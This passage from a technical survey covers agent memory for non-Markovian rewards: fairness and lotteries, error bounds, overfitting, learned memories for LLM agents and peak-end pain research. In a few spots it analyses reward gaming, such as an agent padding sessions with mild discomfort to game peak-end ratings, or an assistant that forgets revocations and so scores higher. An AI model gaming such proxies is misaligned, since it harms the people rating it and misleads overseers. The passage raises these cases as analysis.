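| FairQCM | Same as Full | Same as Min |

FairQCM, their own method, has the same memory as one of the simpler agents in each simulation but adds extra training data. It adapts the method that Toro Icarte and colleagues use for reward machines, generating imagined experiences with other memory values instead of other machine states. For example, after the server gives a doughnut to a customer, FairQCM also computes the rewards that would have followed if every customer had already received one or two more. This gives up to 32 imagined experiences for each real one.

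The learner must choose these other memory values before it sees the action's outcome. If it generated extra experiences only after winning a lottery, for instance, it would overestimate the chance of winning. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, with this precaution, tabular FairQCM converges to an optimal policy, as the reward-machine version does.

FairQCM achieved the highest fairness scores of the learning agents in both simulations. It used the same memory as Full in one simulation and as Min in the other, so its advantage didn't come from remembering more. Some of the advantage may have come from larger training batches. In the doughnut task, FairQCM learned from batches of 2,048 experiences, while Full, Min and Reset used batches of 64.

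In both simulations, the recurrent network, which had to learn what to remember, did better than some of the agents with hand-designed memories. It also learned sooner to avoid wasting doughnuts. Alamdari and colleagues attribute this to its focus on the recent past. They consider such networks workable when a memory is hard to design by hand.

The size of a memory is also a poor guide to how well it suits the score. In the loan task, the two groups' counts can form 861 pairs, but only their difference, which has 81 possible values, affects fairness. Min keeps that difference, so it keeps everything the fairness score needs. With the doughnuts, Min treats the counts (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (11, 10, 10, 10, 10) as the same, although the rewards are about 0.7 and 12.1. In both cases the right choice is to serve someone other than the first customer if possible, but the learner sees very different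 rewards for what looks like the same situation.

### Remembering that someone had a chance

Fairness can also depend on the chance each person had of receiving a good, which a count of doses or doughnuts leaves out. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's theory with a case that Bradley and Stefánsson (2025) discuss in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. A decision maker can give a good to one of two equally deserving people, give it to the other, or toss a coin. Many people prefer the toss because it gives both a chance. Under Harsanyi's theory, the three options have equal value because one of the two people ends up with the good in each. Preferring the toss also violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition on mixtures, which Pitis's theorem assumes.

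Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, asked what should happen after a coin toss. As Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) retell the case in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, a mother has one treat that she can't divide, and she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of her children, Abby or Ben. Abby wins the toss. Ben then points out that, by his mother's own preferences, another toss would be better than giving the treat to Abby. She replies, "sorry kid, you had your chance."

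Just after the toss, the mother still has one treat and two children who want it. If she forgot each toss immediately, she would keep tossing and never hand over the treat. To act as she intends, she needs three memory values: "not tossed yet", "Abby won" and "Ben won".

A record that the coin landed heads and Abby got the treat isn't enough to judge whether the mother was fair, because it doesn't show what she would have done on tails. If she would have tossed again until Abby won, Ben never had a chance, yet the observations and actions would be the same as in a fair toss. Checking her fairness requires knowing the rule she was following, which she might have announced before the toss. An agent that uses lotteries to treat people fairly should therefore record the rule as well as the result.

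Ben's argument relies on what decision theorists call consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that another toss would be unfair to Abby. If the mother tosses again only when Ben loses, his overall chance is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and Abby's is ¼. They also mention a simpler explanation, that Abby owns the treat once she has won. In that case the mother has to remember only whose treat it is, not what chance each child had.

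Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether the past chance belongs in the memory or in the description of the outcome. A designer could treat "Abby gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abby gets the treat without a toss" as different outcomes. Preferring the toss then no longer violates the condition on mixtures, and the mother can follow through on the toss while considering only the outcomes still available. But she can't tell which outcome she would bring about unless she remembers the toss, so redescribing the outcomes doesn't reduce the memory she needs.

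Following through on a coin toss is harder to defend when it wastes something. Bradley and Stefánsson consider a choice between giving a good to one person outright and tossing a coin between two others, where the toss slightly reduces what the winner gets. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to the person left out of the toss would avoid the loss. They argue that this would destroy a benefit the other two got from having a chance. Their argument requires that a chance be worth something even to the person who loses. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, denies that fairness applies to how chances are distributed. If he is right, an agent need not remember past chances for the sake of fairness.

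In an experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, 20 lottery tickets were split between two poor families in Kenya, one of which would win $10. A computer had already assigned ten of the tickets, often unequally, and participants divided the other ten. If the computer had given eight to one family and two to the other, a participant could make the chances equal by giving two to the first and eight to the second. Participants then learned whether the winning ticket was among the ten they had divided and, if it was, could divide those ten again.

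In 44.3% of 478 cases, participants first equalised the overall chances, then switched to splitting their own tickets five and five after the draw. They equalised the overall chances and kept that division in only 17.2% of cases. With the tickets above, switching to an even split gives the family the computer favoured an overall chance of 65%. Participants who switched usually explained that they were equalising the chances both times, and many chose to make the same switch when they had to give instructions before the draw.

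The experiment differs from Machina's case because neither family had yet won when participants revised their choices. But it shows that "give both families an equal chance" can describe two objectives with different memory requirements. An agent must remember how it first divided the tickets if it equalises the chances as they stood at the start, but not if it equalises the remaining chances.

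## What an imperfect memory costs, and what a larger one costs to learn

A memory learned from data is rarely exactly sufficient. The agent may slightly misestimate some rewards, or merge histories that differ a little. A larger memory can reduce these errors, but the agent then needs more data to learn what to do at each memory value.

### Two errors and a bound

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, call a memory an information state if the agent can compute two things from it: the expected reward of each action, and the probabilities of the memory's own next value. They prove that an agent can maximise reward with such a memory as well as with the full history. An approximate information state allows an error in each:

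- ε is the largest error in the expected reward, over all histories and actions.
- δ is the largest distance between the true probabilities of the next memory value and the agent's estimates of them, again over all histories and actions.

Suppose the agent chooses the plan that looks best according to these estimates, and let α be a limit on its error in judging any future total. The next step contributes at most ε through its reward and γρδ through the prediction, where ρ converts errors in probability into errors in value. Later steps contribute at most γα. Setting α = ε + γρδ + γα and solving gives

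α = (ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ).

The agent may underrate the best plan by up to α and overrate its own by up to α, so it loses at most 2α.

If δ adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, ρ is at most half the range of possible totals. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is then at most

2ε / (1 − γ) + γδ / (1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.9, this bound is 20ε + 90δ, and the highest possible total is 10. Suppose every reward estimate is within 0.01 of the truth and every prediction misplaces at most 1% of the probability. Then ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, because the misplaced 1% counts once where it is missing and once where it is extra. The agent loses at most 0.2 + 1.8 = 2 points. Prediction errors can lower the total more because a wrong next memory value can distort the agent's estimate of everything that follows. For γ = 0.99, the same errors give a bound of 200 points, which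 guarantees nothing because the highest possible total is 100.

The true loss can also be far below the bound. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a machine whose wear the agent can't see. In a simple version, a working machine breaks with probability 0.1 at each step it runs, and stays broken until the agent services it. Running earns 1 point if the machine works at the start of the step, while servicing earns no points and makes the machine as good as new. The agent has to count the steps since the last service. If it stops counting at 30, it merges histories in which the chance that the machine still works ranges from 4.2% down to almost zero. Estimating the reward at 0.021 in all of them makes ε about 0.021, and δ is 0 because the next count is always certain. For γ = 0.9, the cap therefore loses at most 0.42 points. The actual loss is zero, because the best plan services the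 machine after every four running steps.

Both errors have to be small. In the load/unload corridor, δ was 0 but ε was 0.5.

### When a small average error hides a large loss

The bound uses the largest errors over all histories, but training usually reduces an average. Subramanian and colleagues minimise the average over recorded steps of

λ × (reward error)² + (1 − λ) × (prediction error)²,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A memory can do well on this average and still fail badly after a rare event.

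Suppose the email assistant earns 1 point for handling a message correctly and 0 otherwise, and one message in 1,000 comes up after the person has revoked an earlier confirmation. If the assistant's memory omits revocations, its best estimate of the reward for deleting is 0.999, so after a revocation it deletes every message it should keep. The estimate is wrong by 0.001 in 999 cases and by 0.999 in the other. Here ε is the larger error, 0.999, so the bound on the loss is about 20 points, twice the highest possible total. Using the average error of about 0.002 in place of ε would wrongly lower the bound to 0.04 points.

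If revocations are as rare in use as in the records, and a wrong deletion is no worse than its reward implies, the average loss is only one point per 1,000 messages. The loss is greater if the person minds a wrong deletion much more than that, or revokes confirmations more often than people did in training. Training also does little to make the agent store the revocation. Omitting it adds about 0.001 to the average squared reward error, while omitting a detail that moves every reward up or down by 0.1 adds 0.01. If the memory has room for only one of them, training favours storing that detail.

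*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) defines the errors in terms of which outcomes are possible, ignoring how likely they are, and proves a similar bound on the loss in worst-case performance. This means a rare revocation matters as much as a common one. However, the paper's learning experiment is a toy problem, and a designer who relies on records still needs another way to know about possible events that the records don't contain.

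### Why a larger memory needs more data

Each yes-or-no detail added to a memory can double the number of situations the agent has to learn about. If 1,024,000 recorded choices are spread evenly across these situations, ten details leave 1,000 choices for each, twenty leave about one, and thirty leave almost every situation with none. In the extreme case, the agent keeps its whole history, and *Divide-and-Remember* (2026), a paper on robot memory, notes that the size of the policy grows exponentially with time.

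Extra details also create coincidences. Suppose the records contain ten choices between deleting and keeping a message, and the memory holds a random yes-or-no detail that has nothing to do with them. The detail matches all ten choices with probability

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

Among 1,000 such details, on average about one will therefore fit perfectly by luck, and there is a 62% chance that at least one does. A learner that finds such a detail cannot tell from these ten records that the fit is accidental.

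A few more records solve this problem. With 17 choices, the expected number of accidental fits among the 1,000 details falls below 0.01, and doubling the number of details requires only one more record to keep it there. But the learner may also combine details. If it checks whether two details agree, it has 499,500 pairs to try, and about 488 of them will fit ten choices by luck. So the amount of data an agent needs depends on both how many details it remembers and which rules it can learn. More data removes accidental fits, but not correlations that hold throughout the training data.

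### Bias and overfitting

*On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability* (François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues, 2017) divides an agent's loss into two parts. Bias is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data, because the agent's memory leaves something out. Overfitting is the additional loss from having limited data. The paper studies agents that learn from fixed records and cannot try new actions.

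Their bound on the bias depends on β, the largest distance between the belief state computed from the memory and the one computed from the full history. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the bias is at most 2β/(1 − γ)³, or 2,000β for γ = 0.9. Subramanian and colleagues later tightened this to 560β.

For overfitting, suppose there are M memory values and A actions, and the records contain n examples of every pair of a memory value and an action. With probability at least 1 − p, the loss from overfitting is at most

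2/(1 − γ)² × √( ln(2M × A^(1+M) / p) / 2n ).

This bound grows roughly with the square root of M/n. With two actions and p = 0.05, keeping the bound the same when memory grows from 8 values to 1,024 requires about 60 times as many examples of each pair. There are also 128 times as many pairs, so the records must be about 7,700 times as large.

François-Lavet and colleagues tested the trade-off on 50 randomly generated worlds with five hidden states, two actions and five observations. In each world, they chose actions at random and recorded between 2 and 5,000 runs of 100 steps each. The agents remembered the last one, two or three observations and the actions between them, which gives 5, 50 or 500 possible memory values. The shortest memory did best with few runs, and the best length increased with the number of runs. An agent with a longer memory needs more data because it must learn about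 more pairs of memory value and action. The longest memory gives roughly 1,000 pairs, and ten runs contain about 1,000 steps, so the agent sees each pair only about once on average.

Neural networks overfitted less than learners that counted outcomes, because a network can apply what it learns from one memory value to similar ones. But the networks still overfitted more with a longer history.

François-Lavet and colleagues also simulated a house with solar panels, a battery and hydrogen storage, using real production data from Belgium. Every hour, the agent decides whether to make hydrogen, turn it back into electricity or do neither. Data from earlier hours help because they contain information about the time of day, the weather and the season. The experimenters trained the agent on one year of data, used a second year to choose when to stop training, and tested it on a third. To make the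 data less varied without shortening the year, they replaced most days in each season with copies of the others. A short history worked better when the data varied little, and a longer one worked better when they varied more.

They consider their bounds too loose for choosing a memory size in practice, and recommend comparing sizes on records held back from training. This finds the size that yields the most reward on typical data, but it is much less reliable for rare events. If one session in 1,000 contains a revocation, a set of 200 held-back sessions has an 82% chance of containing none.

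### Splitting a memory only where it changes the reward

An agent can start with a tiny memory and enlarge it only where that helps, rather than use a size chosen in advance. McCallum proposed this in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (1993). His agent begins with a few internal states and splits one only if doing so helps predict future reward. The method was slow and considered only one step of the past when judging a split. In *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* (1995), McCallum's agent instead stored its raw experiences and sorted them into a tree, which made longer memories possible.

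McCallum's *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (1996) describes the next version, U-Tree, which can also ignore parts of an observation. Each leaf of the tree is a memory value, and at first there is only one. Each fork checks one feature of one recent step, such as the last action or the colour of the object the agent is looking at now. The algorithm tries out forks below the existing leaves and compares the future rewards of the experiences that fall on each side. If the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistical test indicates that these rewards come from different distributions, the algorithm keeps the fork. It can try several levels of forks at once, because two features may matter only in combination.

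McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated highway, where the agent steers between slower and faster trucks but can't control its speed. It loses 10 points when it scrapes a slower truck and 1 point while a faster one is honking behind it, and otherwise gains 0.1 per step. It can look at only one place at a time, so it sometimes has to remember three steps. There are more than 2,500 possible sensor readings, so a fixed three-step memory could take over 15 billion values. U-Tree needed 143, and it drove better than a policy an expert had spent two hours writing.

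At a 1% significance level, about ten out of 1,000 irrelevant forks would pass the test by coincidence. The test may also miss a real difference in reward when an event is rare, because there are only a handful of examples.

### Adding a prediction of the next memory value

Learning only from future reward is slow when rewards are rare. The self-predictive memories that Ni and colleagues study also learn to predict their own next value, so they get a training signal at every step, even without a reward.

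A 2024 paper compared three kinds of memory, trained with otherwise the same algorithm. The first learned only long-run values, like McCallum's. The second also learned to predict its own next state, and the third learned to predict the next observation instead.

In simulated robot-control tasks with between 16 and 256 random numbers added to each observation, memories that predicted observations got worse much faster than self-predictive ones as the random numbers increased. Surprisingly, memories that learned only values did worst, although they had no need to predict the random numbers. In 20 maze-like tasks that gave a reward only on completion, predicting observations worked best, self-prediction came second, and learning values alone came last. These observations contained no added noise, so less of the learning was wasted on predicting them. A memory that needs to hold less can therefore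 still be harder to learn.

To stop the memory from becoming constant, Ni and colleagues have the agent predict the output of a separate copy of its memory network. They move the copy slowly towards the current network instead of training it directly. Without this precaution, the memory's values varied along fewer dimensions and the agents earned less reward.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still relies on these criteria. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) lists many systems that learn a memory by predicting the reward and the next observation, and cites Subramanian and colleagues for the proof that such a memory is enough to act optimally. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) presents Adaptive Stacking, in which an agent learns which observations to keep in a fixed number of slots. The method still ranks policies correctly, assuming the discarded observations don't matter for predicting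 value. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) evaluates a language-model agent's memory by the quality of the agent's decisions. It derives an exact condition for when the agent can forget a distinction, and the trade-off between memory size and loss of decision quality.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, keep the language model fixed and search for a short program that updates its memory. They also use a language model to revise and combine candidate programs, and keep those that preserve task success with less text. They tested the programs on ten families of tasks in two text-based simulations, one about household chores and the other about school science. The programs reduced the text sent to the model by up to 71% in the household simulation and up to 57% in the science simulation. The success rate was 1.7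 percentage points higher than with the full history, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.8 points lower to 5.3 points higher. People can read each program to see exactly what it discards.

Chittepu and colleagues compare three standards for an agent's memory. The strictest requires the agent to choose nearly the same actions as it would with the full history. A weaker one requires nearly the same success rate. The weakest, which they propose, requires only that the success rate not fall much, so the agent may behave quite differently. They prove that every memory that meets a stricter standard also meets the weaker ones, so a weaker standard may allow a smaller memory.

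Other methods don't rely only on reward to choose what to remember. In *Descriptive History Representations* (2025), a memory is sufficient relative to a chosen function of the history, and the agent learns the memory by answering questions about that history. Before the robot starts, *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the robot's instruction to select a few facts to track.

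### What each method can drop when the reward is incomplete

If the written reward gives the email assistant one point for every deleted message, whether or not the person has revoked the confirmation, then a memory without revocations can have ε = 0 and δ = 0. The bound then guarantees that the assistant loses none of this reward. But if the reward reflects what the person wants, with 1 for a correct deletion and 0 for a wrong one, the same memory has an ε of at least 0.5, as in the corridor.

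The table shows whether meeting each standard exactly requires the memory to keep the revocation. In the middle column, the person complains after wrong deletions, but the complaints don't affect the reward or anything else the assistant sees.

| What the memory must preserve | If the person complains | If the person never notices |
|---|---|---|
| Future reward, as in U-Tree | No | No |
| Reward and the memory's own next value | No | No |
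| Reward and the next observation | Yes | No |
| Task success | No | No |
| The actions chosen with the full history | If the agent would obey the revocation | If the agent would obey the revocation |
| Answers to chosen questions | If a question asks about it | If a question asks about it |
| Facts selected from the instruction | If the selection includes it | If the selection includes it |

"No" means only that the memory may drop the revocation, not that it will.

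If success means an empty inbox, forgetting can even raise an assistant's score, because an assistant that has forgotten revocations deletes more messages than one that obeys them. Chittepu and colleagues' task-success standard allows such improvements. Requiring the same actions as an assistant with the full history would rule this out if that assistant obeys revocations, even though the reward doesn't account for them. But it would also preserve that assistant's mistakes. Chittepu and colleagues measure differences in action as an average over histories, so a memory that leads to the wrong action after one revocation in 1,000 messages would still come close to meeting this requirement.

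## Evidence that people judge events by their history

A learned memory can only be as good as the rewards or labels used to train it, and those ultimately come from people. If people judged a course of events by judging each moment separately and adding up the results, a Markovian reward could represent their judgments. Psychologists have tested whether people judge this way most directly with pain, because participants can report how much they hurt at each moment and later judge the whole episode.

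### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, put 32 male students through two unpleasant trials. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most students still found painful. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

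Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one plus more, and nobody trying to minimise pain would choose it. On a scale from 0 to 14, average discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by about 2.7 during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a replication without moment-by-moment reports, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

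Seventeen of the 32 students correctly remembered which trial was longer, nine noticed no difference and six got it wrong. Their choices correlated only weakly with their judgments of length (0.16) but strongly with their judgments of overall discomfort (0.80).

Kahneman and colleagues explain the choices by what is now called the peak-end rule, according to which people judge an episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last one. People largely ignore how long the episode lasted, which is called duration neglect. In an earlier study that the paper describes, people read a stranger's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The longer series has a higher total (19 versus 15) but a lower average of peak and end (6 versus 8).

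A Markovian reward could reproduce this ranking only if it were positive for a discomfort of 4. It would then also rank five minutes of moderate discomfort above no discomfort.

### Colonoscopy patients

Redelmeier and Kahneman, in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996), studied 154 patients undergoing colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 undergoing a treatment for kidney stones. The amount of pain patients remembered correlated strongly with how much they felt at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as particularly unpleasant.

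In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then ran a randomised trial to test whether a milder ending would change how patients remembered the procedure. They assigned 682 patients to a standard colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients did not know which procedure they had.

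| | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain during the procedure (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Total discomfort as remembered (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Patients who later had another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients remembered the extended procedures as less painful, but the trial is weaker evidence of duration neglect than the cold-water experiment. The extended procedures were only about a minute longer on average. Multiplying average pain by length gives about 99 units for the standard group and 97 for the extended group, so the patients who remembered less pain may not have suffered more in total. Remembered discomfort was also more closely correlated with average pain (0.56) than with pain at the peak (0.44) or the end (0.33), and its correlation with length was again weak (0.10).

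The difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and abnormal findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 96% higher.

### How far the peak-end rule holds

The rule also applies to experiences other than pain. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, found that the length of pleasant and unpleasant film clips had little effect on how people rated them afterwards. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from studies of many kinds of experience. Peaks and ends correlated at 0.58 with later judgments, and the effect of length was close to zero.

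However, the plain average of all moments predicted later judgments about as well as peaks and ends did. This is a problem for the peak-end rule, because an episode with a bad peak and a bad end usually has a bad average too. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies of everyday life found correlations of about 0.8 between the peak and the average. Many of those studies also had fewer than 80 participants, and some did not control for the average.

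Scharbert and colleagues asked 1,889 people how they felt several times a day for four weeks, which produced 131,575 reports, and then asked them to look back on how they had felt. Peaks and ends had a disproportionate influence on these later judgments, even after the researchers accounted for the average of the daily reports. The size of the effect depended on the wording of the question, and the best or worst week had more influence than the best or worst moment.

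Other work finds limits to the influence of peaks and ends. An earlier study had reported that adding a less desirable gift to a very desirable one makes people less satisfied, but *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) found no such effect in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) reviews evidence that the influence of peaks and ends fades somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. It also cites research in three national samples in which people judged whole days mostly by the average, weighted by time, and largely ignored how the day ended. However, *Affective integration in climate change communication* (2026) cites replications of peak and end effects with pictures, smells and memory tasks, and evidence that the effects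 are stronger in longer sequences.

The evidence that people give too little weight to an event's length is stronger than the evidence for any exact formula. People in these studies reported their own feelings, so the results do not establish how people would judge an assistant's work.

### What an agent would have to remember

Suppose an agent controls a painful procedure and sees the patient's current pain as a whole number from 0 to 14. If its objective is to minimize total pain, it can act well without remembering earlier readings, but to get the best peak-end score it has to remember the worst reading so far.

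Suppose the current pain is 3, and the agent can either stop now or continue through one reading of 7 and then one of 1. Lower scores are better.

| Worst pain so far | Peak-end score if it stops | Peak-end score if it continues | Pain added by continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

An agent that minimises total pain should stop in both cases. One that minimises the peak-end score should continue only if the patient has already felt worse pain, because then the reading of 7 does not raise the peak.

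An agent that only has to act needs more memory under the peak-end rule than under the total, but scoring an episode takes less. The peak-end score requires at most 15 memory values, one for each possible peak, because the agent can see the latest reading. The total can take 1,261 values after 90 readings, and the number keeps growing. The peak-end rule therefore requires little memory from a person who has to judge a long episode afterwards.

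### Learning from labels that depend on history

Designers often learn a reward function from people's judgments of an agent's behaviour. The usual method assumes that a person gives each step a score that ignores earlier steps, and then adds up the scores. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, instead gave the judge a hidden state m that changes as the judge watches:

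total = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, mₜ₊₁), where mₜ₊₁ = δ(mₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The judge's memory thus has the same form as an agent's. A recurrent neural network learns the reward R and the update rule δ from the totals alone. During training, the agent also observes the network's hidden state, which makes the reward Markovian again.

In one of the five tasks, treasure has value only if the agent has already collected a key, but the agent sees only its own position. The table shows the average squared errors on this task. The three recurrent networks differ in how they turn the hidden state into rewards.

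| Model of the judge | Error in the total | Error in each step's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Recurrent, predicts only the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Recurrent, adds up step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Recurrent, also sees the latest step directly | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The recurrent network with the smallest error in the total reward was almost as inaccurate as the Markovian model on the rewards for individual steps. A model can therefore fit people's overall judgments well and still guide an agent poorly on individual steps.

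All the labels in these experiments came from a program whose rules the researchers knew. The results show that a network can recover a dependence on history built into the labels, but not that people's labels contain one. Early and colleagues also point out that the hidden state may represent either a fact about the world that the person noticed, such as the key, or an effect of earlier events on the person's mood or judgment.

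Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used labels from real people, namely themselves. They watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots and chose the better clip in each pair. Their model gives each clip the score

score = Σₜ wₜrₜ,

where the reward rₜ depends on the clip up to step t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. The chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

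e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

The peak-end rule is a special case, with half the weight on the most intense step, half on the last step and none elsewhere.

The table shows how well agents did when trained with each learned reward. Scores for the robot arm are success rates in percent, and the other scores are on a scale set by expert performance.

| Reward used to train the agent | Mazes | Hopping and walking | Robot arm |
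|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian, learned from the labels | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Dependent on history, with equal weights | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.3 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| The benchmark's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

Dependence on history cannot fully explain these gains. The recurrent model in the second row also used the history, yet it did little better than the Markovian one in the mazes and worse with the robot arm. Preference Transformer also did well when a program produced the labels by adding up Markovian rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history may just produce rewards that are easier to learn from. The agents' policies took only the current state as input, so they could not account for any earlier events their rewards depended on.

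The people and the program often disagreed about which clip was better. In one example, the person considered which way the robot was heading. But the heading may matter because of where the robot will go next, and a reward based on the current state can capture that.

The clearest example of dependence on history is a robot that learned to do a double backflip. The reward has to count rotations, and an agent trained with a Markovian reward did not learn the backflip. But the researchers chose a task that depends on history, so the result is weak evidence about how people judge events in general.

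### A theory of preferences that depend on the past

Both of these models assume a particular form of memory, whereas Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives it from a person's preferences. In each of a fixed number of periods, the person observes a state of the world and chooses how much to consume. Haskell's full-history state system consists of the possible histories at each period, a function that gives the current state for any history, and a rule that adds the newest consumption and state to the history.

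The person's preferences compare whole life paths, each made up of a past and a plan for the future. This allows comparisons such as the same plan after a traumatic past and after a happy one. Fixing the past at h gives a conditional preference, which ranks future plans for someone with that history:

f ≽ₕ g if and only if (h, f) ≽ (h, g).

Haskell then treats two histories as equivalent if:

- they end in the same state of the world;
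- the person is indifferent between them when the same plan follows both;
- they are still equivalent after any further step that is the same for both.

These classes are closely related to the Myhill–Nerode classes, but use a person's preferences instead of a given score. Under Haskell's conditions, a policy that uses only the class of the history can do as well as any policy that uses the full history, provided the available options also depend only on the class. Any other summary from which the person's preferences can be computed step by step must distinguish at least these classes.

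Habit is a simple example. Suppose that how much a person enjoys spending depends on a habit level, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new amount spent. If the person spends 20, the level rises to 10, and if they then spend 30, it rises to 20. If they instead spend 40 first, the level rises to 20, and spending 20 next leaves it there. If nothing else about the past matters to the person, an agent can store the same memory value for both histories whenever they end in the same state of the world.

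The classes can still be finer than an agent needs in order to act. Haskell's definition puts two pasts in different classes if a person would feel worse off after one of them, even if they would make the same choices after both.

Like Pitis's theorem, Haskell's assumes dynamic consistency, which the students in the cold-water experiment may have violated. Kahneman and colleagues believe that a student who chose the long trial would still have taken a dry towel if offered one after 60 seconds. He would then prefer the long trial beforehand but prefer to stop at 60 seconds, when the trials begin to differ. If so, Haskell's theorem does not apply to him, and the designer must decide which preference the agent should follow.

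### Which kinds of dependence people endorse

People often want the past to be taken into account. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished historical principles of justice, under which the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about, from end-state principles, under which it depends only on who has what. If two people each have a bicycle, but one bought hers and the other stole his, there is no difference between them under an end-state principle. An agent that follows a historical principle has to remember the theft.

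Everyday obligations work in the same way, and they differ in how long the agent has to remember them.

| Reason | What the agent must remember | When it can forget |
|---|---|---|
| A promise | What it owes, and to whom | When it has kept the promise, or the person releases it |
| Consent | What the person has agreed to | When the person withdraws consent or the matter is closed |
| Desert | What each person did that counts | When it has given everyone what they deserve |
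| Turn-taking | Whose turn is next | When the sharing ends |

Honouring the result of a fair coin toss belongs in the same group. In all these cases, a person can explain why the past matters and would usually still think it matters after reflection.

None of the students in the cold-water experiment mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and one muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. However, they did not ask the students to choose again after an explanation, so it is unknown how many would have changed their choice.

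People might also disown the effect of sunk costs on their choices. Suppose a project has used 90 units of a 100-unit budget, and finishing it would cost 8 more and bring in 5. Finishing would lose another 3 units, however much has already been spent. A person who wants to finish only because of the 90 units is probably making a mistake. But a person who promised a colleague to finish may make the same choice for a reason that many people would endorse. A model that learns only from choices may be unable to distinguish these reasons.

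### Whether an agent should copy the effects people disown

One argument for copying them is that people have to live with their memories. Patients who ranked colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences were less likely to return than those who ranked it as the least bad (45% against 64%). If a milder ending brings more people back for screening, it could save lives. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) argues that extending the procedure to make its ending milder would benefit patients and cost the health system little. But it describes the return rates in the trial as significantly higher, and the difference was significant only after adjustment.

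Another argument is that an agent should respect people's choices. Kahneman and colleagues note that we usually trust a choice more when the person has tried both options, and people who have tried both tend to prefer the longer one. An agent that overrides that preference puts its designer's theory of rational choice above people's own experience.

But the extension causes pain that serves no immediate medical purpose. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree to it if doctors described it as extra pain for the sake of a better memory. Armitage concludes that hiding the reason from patients fails to respect their autonomy, but that explaining it may destroy the effect on memory. Armitage also rejects the defence that the pain is only a side effect, because the doctor uses the milder pain as a means to the better memory.

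The case against copying how people judge events is stronger when an agent learns from ratings people give afterwards. If those ratings follow the peak-end rule, the agent can improve its score by adding a mildly unpleasant stretch to the end of a bad session. It would then be pursuing a proxy objective, and the people giving the ratings might never notice. Reducing the worst pain is an improvement by either standard, since it lowers both the peak and the total.

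The choice of objective also determines which mistakes a designer can correct later. An agent trained only on peak-end ratings has no reason to remember how long an episode lasted or how much pain it contained. If people later decide that length should count, the agent cannot recover the length from the peak and the latest reading. Storing both the peak and the total for 90 readings takes at most 15 bits and lets the designer use either objective.

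An agent also cannot always avoid a disowned effect by forgetting. In the project example, the agent should ignore the 90 units when it decides whether finishing is worthwhile, but it needs the same number to know that only 10 units are left. The designer therefore has to control how the agent uses the number rather than delete it.

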